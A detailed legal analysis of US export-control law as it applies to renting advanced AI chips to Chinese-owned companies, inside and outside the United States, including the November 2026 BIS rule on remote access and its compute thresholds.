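The government has partly accepted this. In its November 2026 press release, BIS said that the new rule would align protections on remote access more closely with controls on "the physical shipment of sensitive American technology". In the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule as a step toward closing "dangerous export control loopholes".

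Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, at a hearing largely about chips reaching China. He said that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into the country but that Nvidia had complied with export controls, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Mollman writes that lawmakers worry about intermediaries in Southeast Asia and remote access as ways around the controls. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Stopping all smuggling would still leave a Chinese company able to rent chips in Texas, because those chips are not going to China.

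The legal argument is that ECRA regulates what people do with items, not the benefit somebody receives from them. A rental moves no chip and releases no technology. Similarly, a foreign manufacturer can pay an American laboratory to test a part on a machine that couldn't be shipped to the manufacturer without a license. The manufacturer gets the test results, which may be all it wanted, but nobody has exported the machine.

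This reply is strong as a reading of the statute. If any valuable use of an item counted as an export, BIS would have had no reason to define the release of technology so carefully, and the separate category of in-country transfers would be largely redundant. Even if BIS relied on the open-ended wording of ECRA's definition, it would have to explain what had left the country. The reply is much weaker as a defense of the policy, because it gives no reason why the rules shouldn't cover rentals.

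Renting chips also differs from owning them in practice, which weakens the objection. An owner can resell the chips, take them apart, or hand them to the military without telling anyone, while a renter depends on a provider that can close the account and that answers to US courts. Closing the account would shut down a customer's chatbot, because it needs the chips every day. It is less effective when a customer trains a model, because the customer needs the chips only until training ends and keeps any weights it has already downloaded.

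Members of Congress have proposed regulating remote access separately from exports, in the Remote Access Security Act (RASA). The bills are consistent with the view that the existing definition of an export does not cover rentals, though Congress sometimes legislates to confirm a power that an agency may already have.

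## US subsidiaries of foreign companies

The subsidiary in the Texas example is a Delaware corporation whose only owner is in Beijing. Some US rules treat it as an American company and others as a Chinese one. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes both subsidiaries and cloud rental as ways for restricted foreign companies to use chips in the United States. The parent can rent the same chips in its own name without an export license, so the subsidiary's ability to rent them doesn't depend on its being legally American. Its status matters for other questions, such as what technical information it may receive and what happens if it takes chips abroad.

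### Three ways to assign a company to a country

| Test | What decides the company's country | Result for the Delaware subsidiary | Where the export rules use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | The law under which its founders formed it | American | The definitions of "foreign person" and "US person" |
| Headquarters | Where it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters | Chinese | The controls on advanced chips |
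| Ownership | Who holds its shares, above some threshold | Chinese | The Affiliates Rule, now suspended, which counts shares held by listed companies |

Place of incorporation is the easiest test of a company's nationality to apply, because states keep public registers, but it is weak evidence of who runs the company. Tencent and Alibaba are incorporated in the Cayman Islands, so neither would count as Chinese under an incorporation test. A headquarters test would count both as Chinese, but exporters would have to trace a customer's parent companies, sometimes through several countries. An ownership test needs a threshold, and owners can keep their stakes just below it.

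### US persons and foreign persons

Under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), a foreign person includes any business that is neither incorporated in the United States nor "organized to do business" there. Ownership is not part of the definition, so a Delaware corporation is not a foreign person even if a Chinese company owns all of it.

The subsidiary is a "United States person" on two grounds, because the term covers both companies organized under federal or state law and "any person in the United States".

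The EAR's definition of a foreign person, in BIS's *Definitions of Terms* as of August 11, 2026, is nearly word for word the same as the statute's. The main definition of a US person also covers a US company's foreign branches, but it applies only to certain provisions, including the restrictions on support for weapons work.

Someone can be both a US person and a foreign person. For example, a Chinese engineer on a work visa in Texas is a foreign person because they are neither a citizen nor a permanent resident, and a US person because they are in the United States. A colleague may therefore need a license to show the engineer controlled source code, and the engineer must follow the same limits on weapons work as an American.

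These definitions matter most to the subsidiary when it receives technology. If a chip designer gives it controlled design files in Texas, the subsidiary's Chinese ownership does not make the disclosure a deemed export. However, access to the files still depends on each employee's status. US citizens and permanent residents can open them, but a Chinese citizen on a work visa may need a license.

Congress probably chose the incorporation test deliberately. In the part of ECRA on foreign boycotts, a US person includes a foreign affiliate "controlled in fact" by an American company, so the drafters knew how to write a test based on control. The rules on reviewing foreign investment also rely on control. *Foreign person*, a page from an older copy of the Code of Federal Regulations, defines the term to include any entity that a foreign national, government or entity controls or could control.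 Under that definition, the Delaware subsidiary would be a foreign person. The same page also describes the reverse case, in which a corporation organized abroad is not a foreign person because US nationals ultimately own and control it.

If Congress extended ECRA's definition to US companies with foreign parents, those companies could still buy or rent chips in Texas without a license, because a deemed export can involve only technology or source code. The change would mainly affect which technology and source code their American staff could read.

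### The headquarters test for chips

BIS introduced the headquarters test on November 17, 2023, to deal with Chinese companies that received chips outside China, because the license requirements based on destination did not cover many other countries. The regulation's example of a company covered by the test was "a PRC-headquartered cloud or data server provider" abroad.

The original version applied only if the exporter had "knowledge" that the chips were going to such a company. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the more powerful group of chips to another section of the EAR, where it became part of a worldwide license requirement. BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Exporters then had reason to ask whether the headquarters test still applied, at least to those chips.

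The confusion lasted a year. On May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that the announcement was a "rule" that BIS had to submit to Congress before it could formally take effect. In *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) expected little practical effect because the office can't make BIS enforce anything. But the decision made it harder to tell which requirements were in force.

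On May 31, BIS answered the exporters' question, saying it was still enforcing the test because the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule. The test applied to "all destinations outside the United States".

The move between sections had also made the test stricter. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) notes that the new section imposed strict liability, so an exporter could break the rule without knowing who the customer's parent was. Rosenbaum and Levitt advised exporters to investigate each customer's corporate structure. BIS has since amended the same section in its November 2026 rule, but there it describes the headquarters test as an existing requirement and the new data center control as its "logical extension".

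The May guidance was less strict for data centers that already had chips. "Until further notice", it did not require "bona fide operators" to stop using, storing or servicing them. BIS did not define the term. Hogan Lovells took the passage to suggest that running such chips would not count as dealing in illegally exported items.

Suppose the subsidiary, which has offices in Houston, orders a thousand advanced chips. Nobody needs an export license if the seller delivers them to Texas. But under the headquarters test, the seller needs one to ship them to the subsidiary's data center in Singapore, even though the buyer, its owner and the chips are the same.

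Since November 19, 2026, advanced chips shipped to Singapore have also needed a license because of the destination itself, so Singapore is no longer a clear example of the headquarters test. Morrison Foerster notes an exclusion for qualifying companies with US headquarters. A subsidiary with its head office in Houston might try to use that exclusion, but the headquarters test would still apply because its ultimate parent is in Beijing. A shipment to Frankfurt shows the test's effect more clearly, because Germany is not among the five countries that BIS added to the destination requirement. Being a US person doesn't help the subsidiary with shipments to either city.

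The chip controls apply to a "transfer (in-country)", which covers only changes within a foreign country and so doesn't include the Texas delivery. The term is separate from a plain "transfer", which BIS defines in the EAR as a shipment or release of items "either within the United States or outside the United States". The wording of the May guidance fits this reading.

As policy, the headquarters test is hard to reconcile with the treatment of domestic sales. If BIS requires a license for chips going to a Chinese company's Frankfurt office because the parent may benefit from them, the same concern applies to chips at the company's Houston office. US authorities can more easily inspect or seize chips in Houston, which is a reason to worry less. BIS didn't weigh these risks in the guidance, which explains a license requirement for exports and so doesn't cover a delivery in Houston.

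### The Entity List and the Affiliates Rule

The Entity List applies to the companies it names. Once BIS lists a company, exporters need a license to send it the items specified in its entry, which can include ordinary goods that would otherwise not need one. The license requirement also covers reexports and in-country transfers.

A company on the Entity List can have a parent from another country, including the United States. BIS had listed a Chinese unit of Arrow Electronics, an American distributor, and removed it in November 2025. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年* (2025) reported that the company had resumed normal business ten days after taking steps to resolve the matter.

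Until September 2025, a listing did not automatically extend to a company's separately incorporated subsidiaries. An exporter could ship to an unlisted subsidiary if no other rule required a license, although the connection was a warning sign that the goods might end up with the listed parent. A listed company could set up a new subsidiary faster than BIS could list it.

BIS tried to fix this with the Affiliates Rule, published on September 30, 2025. Under the rule, a company faces the same restrictions as its listed owners if their combined stake, direct or indirect, is at least 50%. For example, if one listed company owns 30% of a German manufacturer and another owns 25%, exports to the manufacturer need a license as if BIS had listed it by name.

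The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year on November 10, 2025, after trade talks between the United States and China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued the suspension through January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) presented the extension as part of the truce between the two countries. The rule is not in force in December 2026, but it will return in January unless BIS acts again.

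If the rule returns, it will add companies to the group whose imports BIS restricts, but it will not require a license for domestic sales, such as a purchase in Texas.

The Affiliates Rule could still affect what a US subsidiary does with a model after training it. Suppose the subsidiary trains a private model in Texas and wants to send the weights to an unlisted research company in Shanghai that is half owned by a listed firm. If the listed firm's entry covers all items subject to the EAR, the subsidiary would need a license once the rule was back in force.

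BIS would also have trouble putting the Delaware subsidiary itself on the Entity List. In the extension notice, BIS describes its power under ECRA to keep a list of "foreign persons" that threaten national security or foreign policy, and a Delaware corporation is not a foreign person. BIS could cite its broader power to take other action necessary to carry out the act, but a court might doubt that this general power lets BIS ignore the limit in the specific one. A denial order is a better fit for a US company that has broken the rules, because it can restrict some dealings inside the country as well as exports.

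### Aivres, an affiliate of a listed company

Aivres, a server maker in California, is the US affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server company on the Entity List. Suppose a supplier sells Aivres a thousand Nvidia chips and delivers them in California, where Aivres will build them into servers.

Inspur's listing does not require a license for that sale, because Aivres is a separate company and the delivery is not an export. Either reason is enough on its own. If the Affiliates Rule came back and Inspur owned at least half of Aivres, the supplier might no longer be able to rely on the first reason, but it could still rely on the second.

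The headquarters test applies to the company that receives the chips, not the one that ships them, so Aivres can sell finished servers to a German company in Frankfurt on the same terms as any other American exporter, provided the customer isn't buying for someone the rules restrict. Aivres would need a license to send the same servers to Inspur anywhere abroad. Inspur may profit from the German sale through its stake in Aivres, but the Entity List restricts the supply of items to Inspur, not its income.

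Suppliers still have reasons to be careful with an affiliate like Aivres. Building servers requires technical documents as well as chips, and some of those documents may contain controlled technology. An Aivres employee who emailed controlled documents to an engineer at Inspur would be exporting them to a listed company. A supplier that knew Aivres planned to pass on documents or chips without a license could be liable too. The effectiveness of the controls depends heavily on how well Aivres separates its work from Inspur's, which a supplier can't easily see.

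### TikTok's US business

Rogelberg reports that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, still owns 19.9% of TikTok's US business. That stake is too small to make the business Chinese under any of the three tests.

A business formed under US law is not a foreign person, however large ByteDance's share is. The headquarters test depends on the "ultimate parent company", which in ordinary usage means the company at the top of a chain of control. A 19.9% shareholder is not normally a parent. If the US business ordered chips for a data center in Frankfurt, ByteDance's shares alone would probably not trigger the requirement. A minority owner can sometimes control a company through contracts or board seats, so an exporter would want to check those as well as the percentage.

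The Affiliates Rule gives the clearest answer because it sets a numerical ownership threshold. Even if the rule were in force and ByteDance were on the Entity List, other listed companies would have to own another 30.1% of the business before the restrictions applied to it.

The business could buy or rent chips inside the United States without an export license, no matter how much of it ByteDance owned.

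Foreign ownership complicates any attempt to measure Chinese use of American chips. Rogelberg points out that some of the rentals in the United States may not serve Chinese AI labs. For example, ByteDance might rent servers in Virginia to run part of an app for American users. Counting contracts by the customer's headquarters would record this as Chinese computing, which correctly identifies the customer but obscures the fact that the work is for people in the United States.

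### A branch without its own incorporation

If the Beijing parent opens an office in Houston without forming a Delaware company, the office is a branch, with no legal existence of its own. The Beijing company is therefore the party to any contract the office signs.

A US branch of a Chinese company is probably a foreign person, because the company is incorporated in China. But ECRA's definition excludes entities "organized to do business in the United States" as well as those incorporated there. A foreign company usually registers with a state before opening an office, and its lawyers could argue that this registration is enough. The phrase more naturally refers to businesses formed in the United States without being incorporated, such as partnerships. Otherwise, a foreign corporation could stop being a foreign person by registering with a state.

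At the same time, the branch is arguably a US person, since that term covers any person in the United States. In its rules on foreign boycotts, BIS gives the example of a foreign corporation that opens an unincorporated office to solicit American orders, and says that the office is a US person. The example shows that BIS can treat an office differently from the company that owns it, but it doesn't settle the question for chips, because the boycott rules have their own definition of the term.

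If a Chinese company's US branch is a foreign person, giving the branch controlled design files in Houston could be a deemed export to China, even if every employee in the office is American. A Chinese company that expects to handle such files therefore has a good reason to incorporate a US subsidiary instead.

For hardware, the branch and the subsidiary are treated the same. The branch can buy or rent chips in Texas because neither transaction is an export. If the Beijing company is on the Entity List, the buyer is the listed company itself rather than an affiliate, but the listing alone would not create a license requirement for chips that stayed in Houston. A denial order or sanctions could still block the sale, and a seller would have strong reasons to ask where the chips were going.

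### A subsidiary that hands its login to Beijing

Suppose a foreign company's US subsidiary rents 4,000 chips in Texas for a year. It signs the contract and pays the bills, then gives the account login to thirty engineers at the parent company's office in Beijing. The engineers upload the training code, run the jobs and decide what to build, and nobody at the subsidiary uses the chips.

The EAR defines an end user as "the person abroad that receives and ultimately uses the exported or reexported items". The parent is abroad and ultimately uses the chips, but it has not received them, and nobody has exported them. The subsidiary isn't abroad. So the rental has no end user under the EAR, even though the parent is the user in the everyday sense. Calling the parent the end user would not prove that an export had taken place, because the definition applies only to items that somebody has already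 exported or reexported.

A change of end user is an in-country transfer only if it happens inside a foreign country. These chips are in Texas, so a change of end user from the subsidiary to the parent is not an in-country transfer.

The subsidiary in effect provides computing to its parent. In a 2009 letter, BIS treated this as a service outside the EAR, and it did not require the provider to own the machines or be unrelated to the customer. BIS was answering a company with different facts, so the letter doesn't guarantee the same result here. Still, the parent could have rented the chips directly, and it would be strange if renting them through an American subsidiary created an export.

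Someone could argue that the subsidiary exports technology when it emails a server password to Beijing. The EAR define technology as information necessary for, among other things, the "operation" of an item, and a password could count as information necessary to operate a server.

This argument is weak. The EAR deal with passwords in a separate provision, which doesn't cover a login that only lets engineers run their own programs. Much of the control list also covers technology for the "use" of an item, which the EAR define as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul "and" refurbishing. The "and" means the technology must cover all six activities, and a password contains no information about how to repair a server.

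Hiding the parent's role does not in itself evade the export rules, because the parent did not need a license. The subsidiary may still break its contract if the provider forbids sharing accounts or refuses customers in China. It may also commit fraud if it lies about who will use the chips. If the parent is under sanctions, the subsidiary could violate them by giving it access.

If the engineers start working on weapons, the subsidiary would need a license to knowingly support that work, because its American incorporation makes it a US person. The requirement would apply even though the chips never left Texas and the engineers were in Beijing, working for another company. The provider is also a US person, but it may see only an American customer with a large electricity bill, and it has much less reason to know what the engineers are doing.

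If the chips were in Frankfurt, the parent company could not avoid the November 2026 rule by renting them through a subsidiary, because BIS wrote the rule to cover "direct or indirect access" to large amounts of computing by companies with Chinese parents.

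## The November 2026 rule on data centers abroad, and why it stops at the US border

The rule, titled "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", is an interim final rule, which means that BIS put it into force before taking comments. It took effect on November 19, 2026, and BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. According to a BIS press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text.

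The November 2026 rule's main addition to the EAR is section 744.24, which requires a license for some chips going to data centers that serve Chinese companies. The rule also adds a license requirement for five countries with a high risk of smuggling and gives chip factories fewer ways to show that a customer's advanced chip is not controlled. Following a recent executive order, BIS now writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI".

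### What triggers the license requirement

Section 744.24 applies to three events that BIS already regulates: exports, reexports, and in-country transfers, which change an item's end use or end user within one foreign country. A company needs a license for any of these if it knows that an advanced computing item will go into a data center that gives a Chinese company a large amount of computing power. BIS uses the headquarters test to decide which customers the rule covers, and it treats companies from Macau and the rest of Country Group D:5 the same way as Chinese companies. The access can be "direct or indirect", so a data center operator probably can't avoid the rule by renting to a reseller that it knows is serving a Chinese company.

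The requirement covers AI chips, the servers containing them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory shipped separately. It also applies to a covered US-origin chip inside a foreign-made server. Elsewhere in the EAR, a foreign product can fall outside BIS's jurisdiction if its US content is small enough, but Morrison Foerster notes that companies can't use that allowance here when they know about the prohibited use.

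The knowledge requirement covers what the company knows at the time of the transaction. Suppose a seller ships 1,000 chips to an operator in Frankfurt after checking its customers and finding only German firms. If the operator signs up the Beijing parent six months later, the seller has not broken section 744.24. A seller that ignored a press release announcing the Beijing contract would be much more likely to have broken it, because knowledge includes "reason to know". BIS expects exporters, data centers and foreign chip factories to do "robust due diligence", including checking for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control of their customers.

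Read literally, the requirement depends on what the data center does, not on which customer will use a particular chip. If the Frankfurt operator already gives the Beijing parent more computing than the rule allows, a seller may need a license to send the operator fifty more chips, even if only a German bank will use them.

BIS will review applications case by case, whereas the Beijing parent would face a presumption of denial if it tried to buy the same chips for its own Frankfurt office. BIS now treats renting chips abroad more like buying them, though still more leniently.

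The rule also excludes "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS considers these a smaller threat to national security. But the chips that run these systems can usually train a language model too, and a provider generally can't see what its customers are computing. An operator that relies on the exclusion will need a way to check that the customer keeps to the permitted use, such as contract terms or technical monitoring.

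### How much computing counts as significant

The license requirement applies when a data center provides Chinese companies with more than 12,000,000 total processing performance (TPP). To calculate a chip's TPP, an exporter takes the number of multiply-and-add steps that it can do per second, in trillions, doubles it because each step counts as two operations, and multiplies by the bit length of the numbers:

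TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length)

The exporter does this for each bit length the chip supports and uses the highest result. The speeds are theoretical maximums that exclude the gains some chips get from skipping zeros in the data. Nvidia's H200, for example, can do about 990 trillion multiply-and-add steps per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 2 × 990 × 8, or 15,800.

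The table shows approximately how many chips it takes to pass the threshold. The first row uses a TPP of 4,800. According to Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*, classification 3A090.a covers any data center chip at or above that limit, and some slower ones. The figures for named chips are calculated from Nvidia's published speeds.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to pass 12,000,000 |
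|---|---|---|
| A chip at the 4,800 limit | 4,800 | 2,501 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia GB200, per AI chip | 40,000 | 301 |
| Nvidia GB300, per AI chip | 60,000 | 201 |

300 chips at 40,000 TPP each total 12,000,000 TPP, which is not over the threshold. Nvidia sells the GB200 in racks of 72 AI chips, so a Chinese customer could rent four full racks without triggering the requirement, but not five. Because BIS fixed the threshold in TPP, the permitted number of chips will fall as chips get faster.

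A company can still train a medium-sized model on four racks. At 16-bit precision, 12,000,000 TPP is a peak speed of 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. If training runs at 40% of that speed, which is reasonable for a well-run job, a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text would take about eight months. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights, would take more than ten years. The threshold therefore prevents the largest training runs, unless a customer can combine capacity from several providers.

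BIS applies the threshold to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. So an operator can't stay under the limit by putting 200 GB200 chips in each of two connected buildings. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

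How to count several Chinese customers is less clear. In the rule's introduction, BIS refers in one place to computing for "companies" headquartered in the restricted countries and in another to computing for "an entity". If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 200 GB200 chips in Frankfurt, neither passes the threshold alone but together they do, so a cautious operator would count their chips together.

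### Changes of use and the 90-day period

The rule also covers chips that reached a foreign data center before it had any Chinese customers. If the data center later starts providing a significant amount of computing to a Chinese customer, the owner, operator or anyone else who makes the transfer needs a license, even if they took no part in the original export.

Suppose the Frankfurt operator in the earlier example wants to rent 400 of its GB200 chips to the Beijing parent. The chips will stay in their racks, but their end use within Germany will change, which BIS treats as an in-country transfer. The operator needs a license before the service starts.

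Data centers that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies before the rule was published have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". This is unusual, since BIS normally fines companies for exporting without a license. The reason may be that continuing an existing service involves no new export or end use. BIS can still make it hard for the operator to get more chips, which is a serious threat to a business that has to replace its hardware every few years.

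### The dispute over past deployments

According to Morrison Foerster, BIS's rule also includes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that Chinese companies used remotely. The question is whether some of the chips in those data centers already needed an export license before November.

The best argument that the older rules already covered chips rented to Chinese companies abroad rests on the word "for". BIS's older wording applied the headquarters test to chips going to certain countries "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, and the November rule uses similar language to describe that earlier requirement. Suppose a Malaysian company signs a ten-year contract with a Chinese AI developer, then orders 20,000 chips and builds a data center that only the developer will use. One could argue that the chips were "for"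 the developer from the start, even though the Malaysian company owned them.

But the example in the older wording was a cloud provider headquartered in China, which would receive the chips itself. BIS had also told providers since 2009 that selling computing capacity was a service outside the EAR. Wiley states in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that, before the November rule, US export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to users in places where the chips themselves would need a license. BIS also describes section 744.24 as a set of "new restrictions," which suggests that the existing requirement did not cover ordinary rentals.

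Nvidia's Jensen Huang took a similar position at the Senate hearing on December 3. Rogelberg quotes him as saying that remote access was "not a loophole of the last policy" but a feature of it. Nvidia has an interest in this reading because it sold many of the chips.

The argument against BIS is strong when an ordinary cloud provider bought chips for many customers and later rented some to a Chinese company. It is weaker when a data center was built for one Chinese customer, especially if that customer chose the chips or paid for them in advance. A court might well treat the two cases differently.

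Whether earlier exports needed a license matters both to companies that have finished shipping and to those still running the chips. If an export needed a license and didn't have one, General Prohibition Ten forbids people who know about the violation from using or servicing the chips. BIS's May 2026 reassurance to "bona fide operators" protects them only "until further notice". A BIS spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the May guidance merely clarified requirements "in place since 2023". That guidance dealt with chips for Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries, so it doesn't settle whether the requirements also covered a chip that a Malaysian company bought to serve one of those firms.

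The dispute is about exported chips, so even if BIS is right about every past deployment abroad, it doesn't follow that a rental in Texas needed a license.

### A condition on the chip

BIS has made the expected rental a reason to require a license for the chip, but it has not reclassified the rental itself as an export. The exporter applies for permission to ship the chips, or the operator applies for permission to change their use, and the Beijing parent doesn't apply for permission to log in.

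BIS had already taken a similar approach in its rule on chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register on January 15, 2026. An applicant for case-by-case review must show that the company receiving the chips will screen its customers and prevent unauthorized remote access. Here too, the condition on remote access is attached to a shipment of chips.

By regulating the chip, BIS can influence cloud deals abroad without claiming a general power over computing services. The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* reported in August 2026 that BIS's powers were built around the movement of physical goods, so it was unclear whether the agency could police cloud deals. The Commerce Department had by then shelved draft rules, including one to limit sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

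For a change of use, regulating the chip is almost the same as regulating the rental. When the Frankfurt operator signs its contract with the Beijing parent, no chips move and only a rental takes place. BIS can require a license because ECRA gives it authority over changes in end use within a foreign country. ECRA's definition of an in-country transfer does not include the same change within the United States.

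Suppose the Texas provider rents 10,000 GB200 chips to the Beijing parent. The chips total 400 million TPP, about 33 times the threshold, and the provider knows who the customer is. But the chips stay in Texas, so none of the three regulated events occurs, and section 744.24 does not require a license, no matter how much computing the provider supplies.

The rule could still affect some chips bound for US data centers. Most advanced AI chips in Texas were made in Taiwan, and factories in other countries assemble many of the servers. In the rule's introduction, BIS describes the control as covering chips for data centers "wherever located". If a supplier sends chips from Taiwan to a server factory in Mexico, knowing that the servers will go to a Texas data center that serves the Beijing parent, the shipment to Mexico is a reexport. The supplier could need a license for it if that phrase is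 read literally.

BIS probably didn't intend this. It repeatedly describes the control as applying to "overseas" or "foreign" data centers, and Rogelberg reports that the rule does not restrict foreign access to data centers in the United States. Even on the literal reading, the provider would need the license to send new chips to Mexico, and it could still rent out every chip it already had in Texas.

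In its press release and the rule's opening statement of purpose, BIS gives no reason for leaving out US sites. It says it wants to stop companies from using data centers "in third countries" to get around export controls. Its other stated concern, that large amounts of computing can train models that help with weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation, applies to data centers in the United States as much as to those abroad. The Commerce Department and BIS did not respond to Rogelberg's request for comment.

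### What remains of the 2009 position

The rule narrows BIS's 2009 position most for providers abroad, which previously could generally ignore their customers' nationality. A provider in Frankfurt with several hundred advanced chips now has to find out where a large customer's ultimate parent is headquartered, or risk making an unlicensed transfer.

A foreign data center can still rent Chinese companies up to 12,000,000 TPP without a license under section 744.24, and can rent any amount to customers from unrestricted countries, although shipping the chips may need a license for another reason. Providers inside the United States can still rely on the 2009 letter's main answer.

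### A Texas site linked to one in Toronto

Suppose the provider rents the Beijing parent 200 GB200 chips in Texas and 200 in Toronto, and runs the two sites as one system. Each site supplies 8 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but together they supply 16 million.

The provider needs a license under section 744.24 to send the chips to Toronto only if the Texas site counts along with the foreign ones, because the Toronto chips will then be part of a linked system that exceeds the limit. The phrase "wherever located" and a definition based on how the sites are networked both support counting Texas, but BIS's stated concern with data centers in third countries supports leaving it out. Companies can ask about this during the comment period, and Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the way it combines sites as key issues to raise.

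The answer could matter a great deal to large cloud companies. Suppose one of them rents thousands of chips in Virginia to Chinese companies and has linked that site to its data centers in Europe. If the Virginia chips count, the company might need a license for every new AI chip it sends to Europe, even if no Chinese customer will use any of them. The rule would then indirectly discourage such rentals in the United States.

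The company could still avoid the requirement by separating the Virginia site from the European ones, so that they no longer operated as a unified whole. The provider in the smaller example could move all of the Beijing parent's work to Texas. It would then no longer need a license in Toronto, and the customer would get just as much computing, even though the rule is meant to restrict that access.

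### Chips that move from Texas to Frankfurt

Suppose the provider has rented 1,000 GB200 chips in Texas to the Beijing parent for a year and now plans to move them to Frankfurt and continue the same service there. The rental in Texas did not need a license, but the shipment to Germany does, because it is an export and the provider knows the chips will supply 40 million TPP to a Chinese company.

If the provider planned to serve only German customers in Frankfurt, section 744.24 would not require a license for the move. It would require one later if the provider offered the Beijing parent more than 12,000,000 TPP there. Leaving a Beijing contract already under negotiation out of the export plan would not avoid the license requirement, because the provider would have the relevant knowledge when it shipped the chips.

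Moving chips into the United States has the opposite effect. If BIS refused a license for the service in Frankfurt, the provider could bring the chips to Texas and rent them to the same customer there. Sending them from Germany to the United States is not a reexport, because a reexport must end in another foreign country. Section 744.24 would not deter the provider, though it might be put off by the cost of moving the servers and finding power for them in Texas.

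### A US-owned data center in Malaysia

Suppose a cloud company headquartered in Seattle wants to send 2,000 GB200 chips to a data center it owns in Malaysia. The rule added a general license requirement for five countries: Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

The company can use the exclusion for businesses whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States if the exporter meets the reporting requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security has posted instructions for these reports on its website and warns that they may change. The exclusion depends on who will receive or use the chips, so it would probably not apply if the Seattle company only rented floor space in its own building to a Malaysian firm that bought the chips itself.

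The exclusion removes only the requirement that applies because the chips are going to Malaysia, not the one in section 744.24. If the Seattle company knows that it will rent 500 of the chips to the Beijing parent, it needs a license to ship them, because 500 chips supply 20 million TPP, which is above the threshold. If it plans to rent the parent only 250, the total is 10 million, which is below the threshold, but renting out another 100 later would be a change of use that requires a license.

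The company's American ownership therefore makes it easier to bring chips into Malaysia, but gives it no special right to rent them to Chinese customers there. The location of the chips matters more, because the company could rent all 2,000 to the Beijing parent without an export license if it installed them in Texas instead.

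## Other legal powers that can reach a rental inside the United States

The November rule depends on something happening to a chip. Several other federal powers, including one held by BIS, apply to services, contracts or ownership, so they can cover a rental of chips that never leave Texas.

### BIS's power over US persons

ECRA also gives the government power over some activities that are not exports. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* requires the president to control "the activities of United States persons, wherever located" that relate to nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, plants for making chemical weapons precursors, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. This power does not require an export, and it covers both the provider and the Delaware subsidiary because both are US persons.

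BIS uses the power in section 744.6 of the EAR. The eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* (version of August 13, 2026) requires a US person to have a license to "support" any of the listed purposes. Support includes performing any contract or service that the person knows "may assist or benefit" one of them. BIS said in 2009 that providing computing capacity could be such a service, so section 744.6 can require a license for a rental in Texas.

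The regulation covers a narrower set of end uses and users than the statute. For China, it mainly covers weapons of mass destruction, missiles and military intelligence. BIS defines a military-intelligence end user as an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of the armed forces or national guard. A naval shipyard or a civilian spy agency would not normally meet that definition.

Since 2022, the statute has given BIS more authority than the regulation uses. ECRA originally referred to "foreign military intelligence services", and BIS wrote a matching restriction in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). In December 2022 Congress changed the phrase to "foreign military, security, or intelligence services", which covers entire armies and police forces. BIS proposed using some of this wider authority in *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls* (2024), which would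 have restricted US persons' support for military end users, military production and intelligence agencies generally. The August 2026 text of the regulation includes none of these proposed restrictions. BIS could therefore restrict cloud services to the Chinese military more than it does now without new legislation, but the restriction would still not cover a Chinese company doing ordinary commercial work.

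BIS can extend section 744.6 further by notifying US persons that they need a license for an activity because it "could involve" support for a listed end use. In October 2022 it used this power to stop US persons from shipping or servicing certain equipment for advanced chip factories in China. The restriction applies whether or not the US person knows of any link between the factory and a weapons program.

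BIS could try to issue a similar notice to cloud providers that rent large numbers of chips to Chinese companies. It would argue that advanced computing, like an advanced chip factory, can contribute to weapons programs. A provider challenging the notice would point out that ECRA covers activities relating to "specific" weapons and services, and that training a shopping assistant relates to none of them. The provider could add that the 2022 notice was about shipping and servicing goods. The outcome is uncertain, but such a notice may be the most direct way for BIS to regulate a Texas rental under existing law. The August 2026 text contains no such notice.

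### The May 2025 guidance on AI training

BIS applied these restrictions to AI in its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which it called an update to earlier advisory opinions. The statement lists three activities that may need a license: exporting chips to a cloud provider that will train models for Chinese companies, switching chips already abroad to that use, and supporting such training as a US person. Only the restriction on support can apply to chips that stay in Texas.

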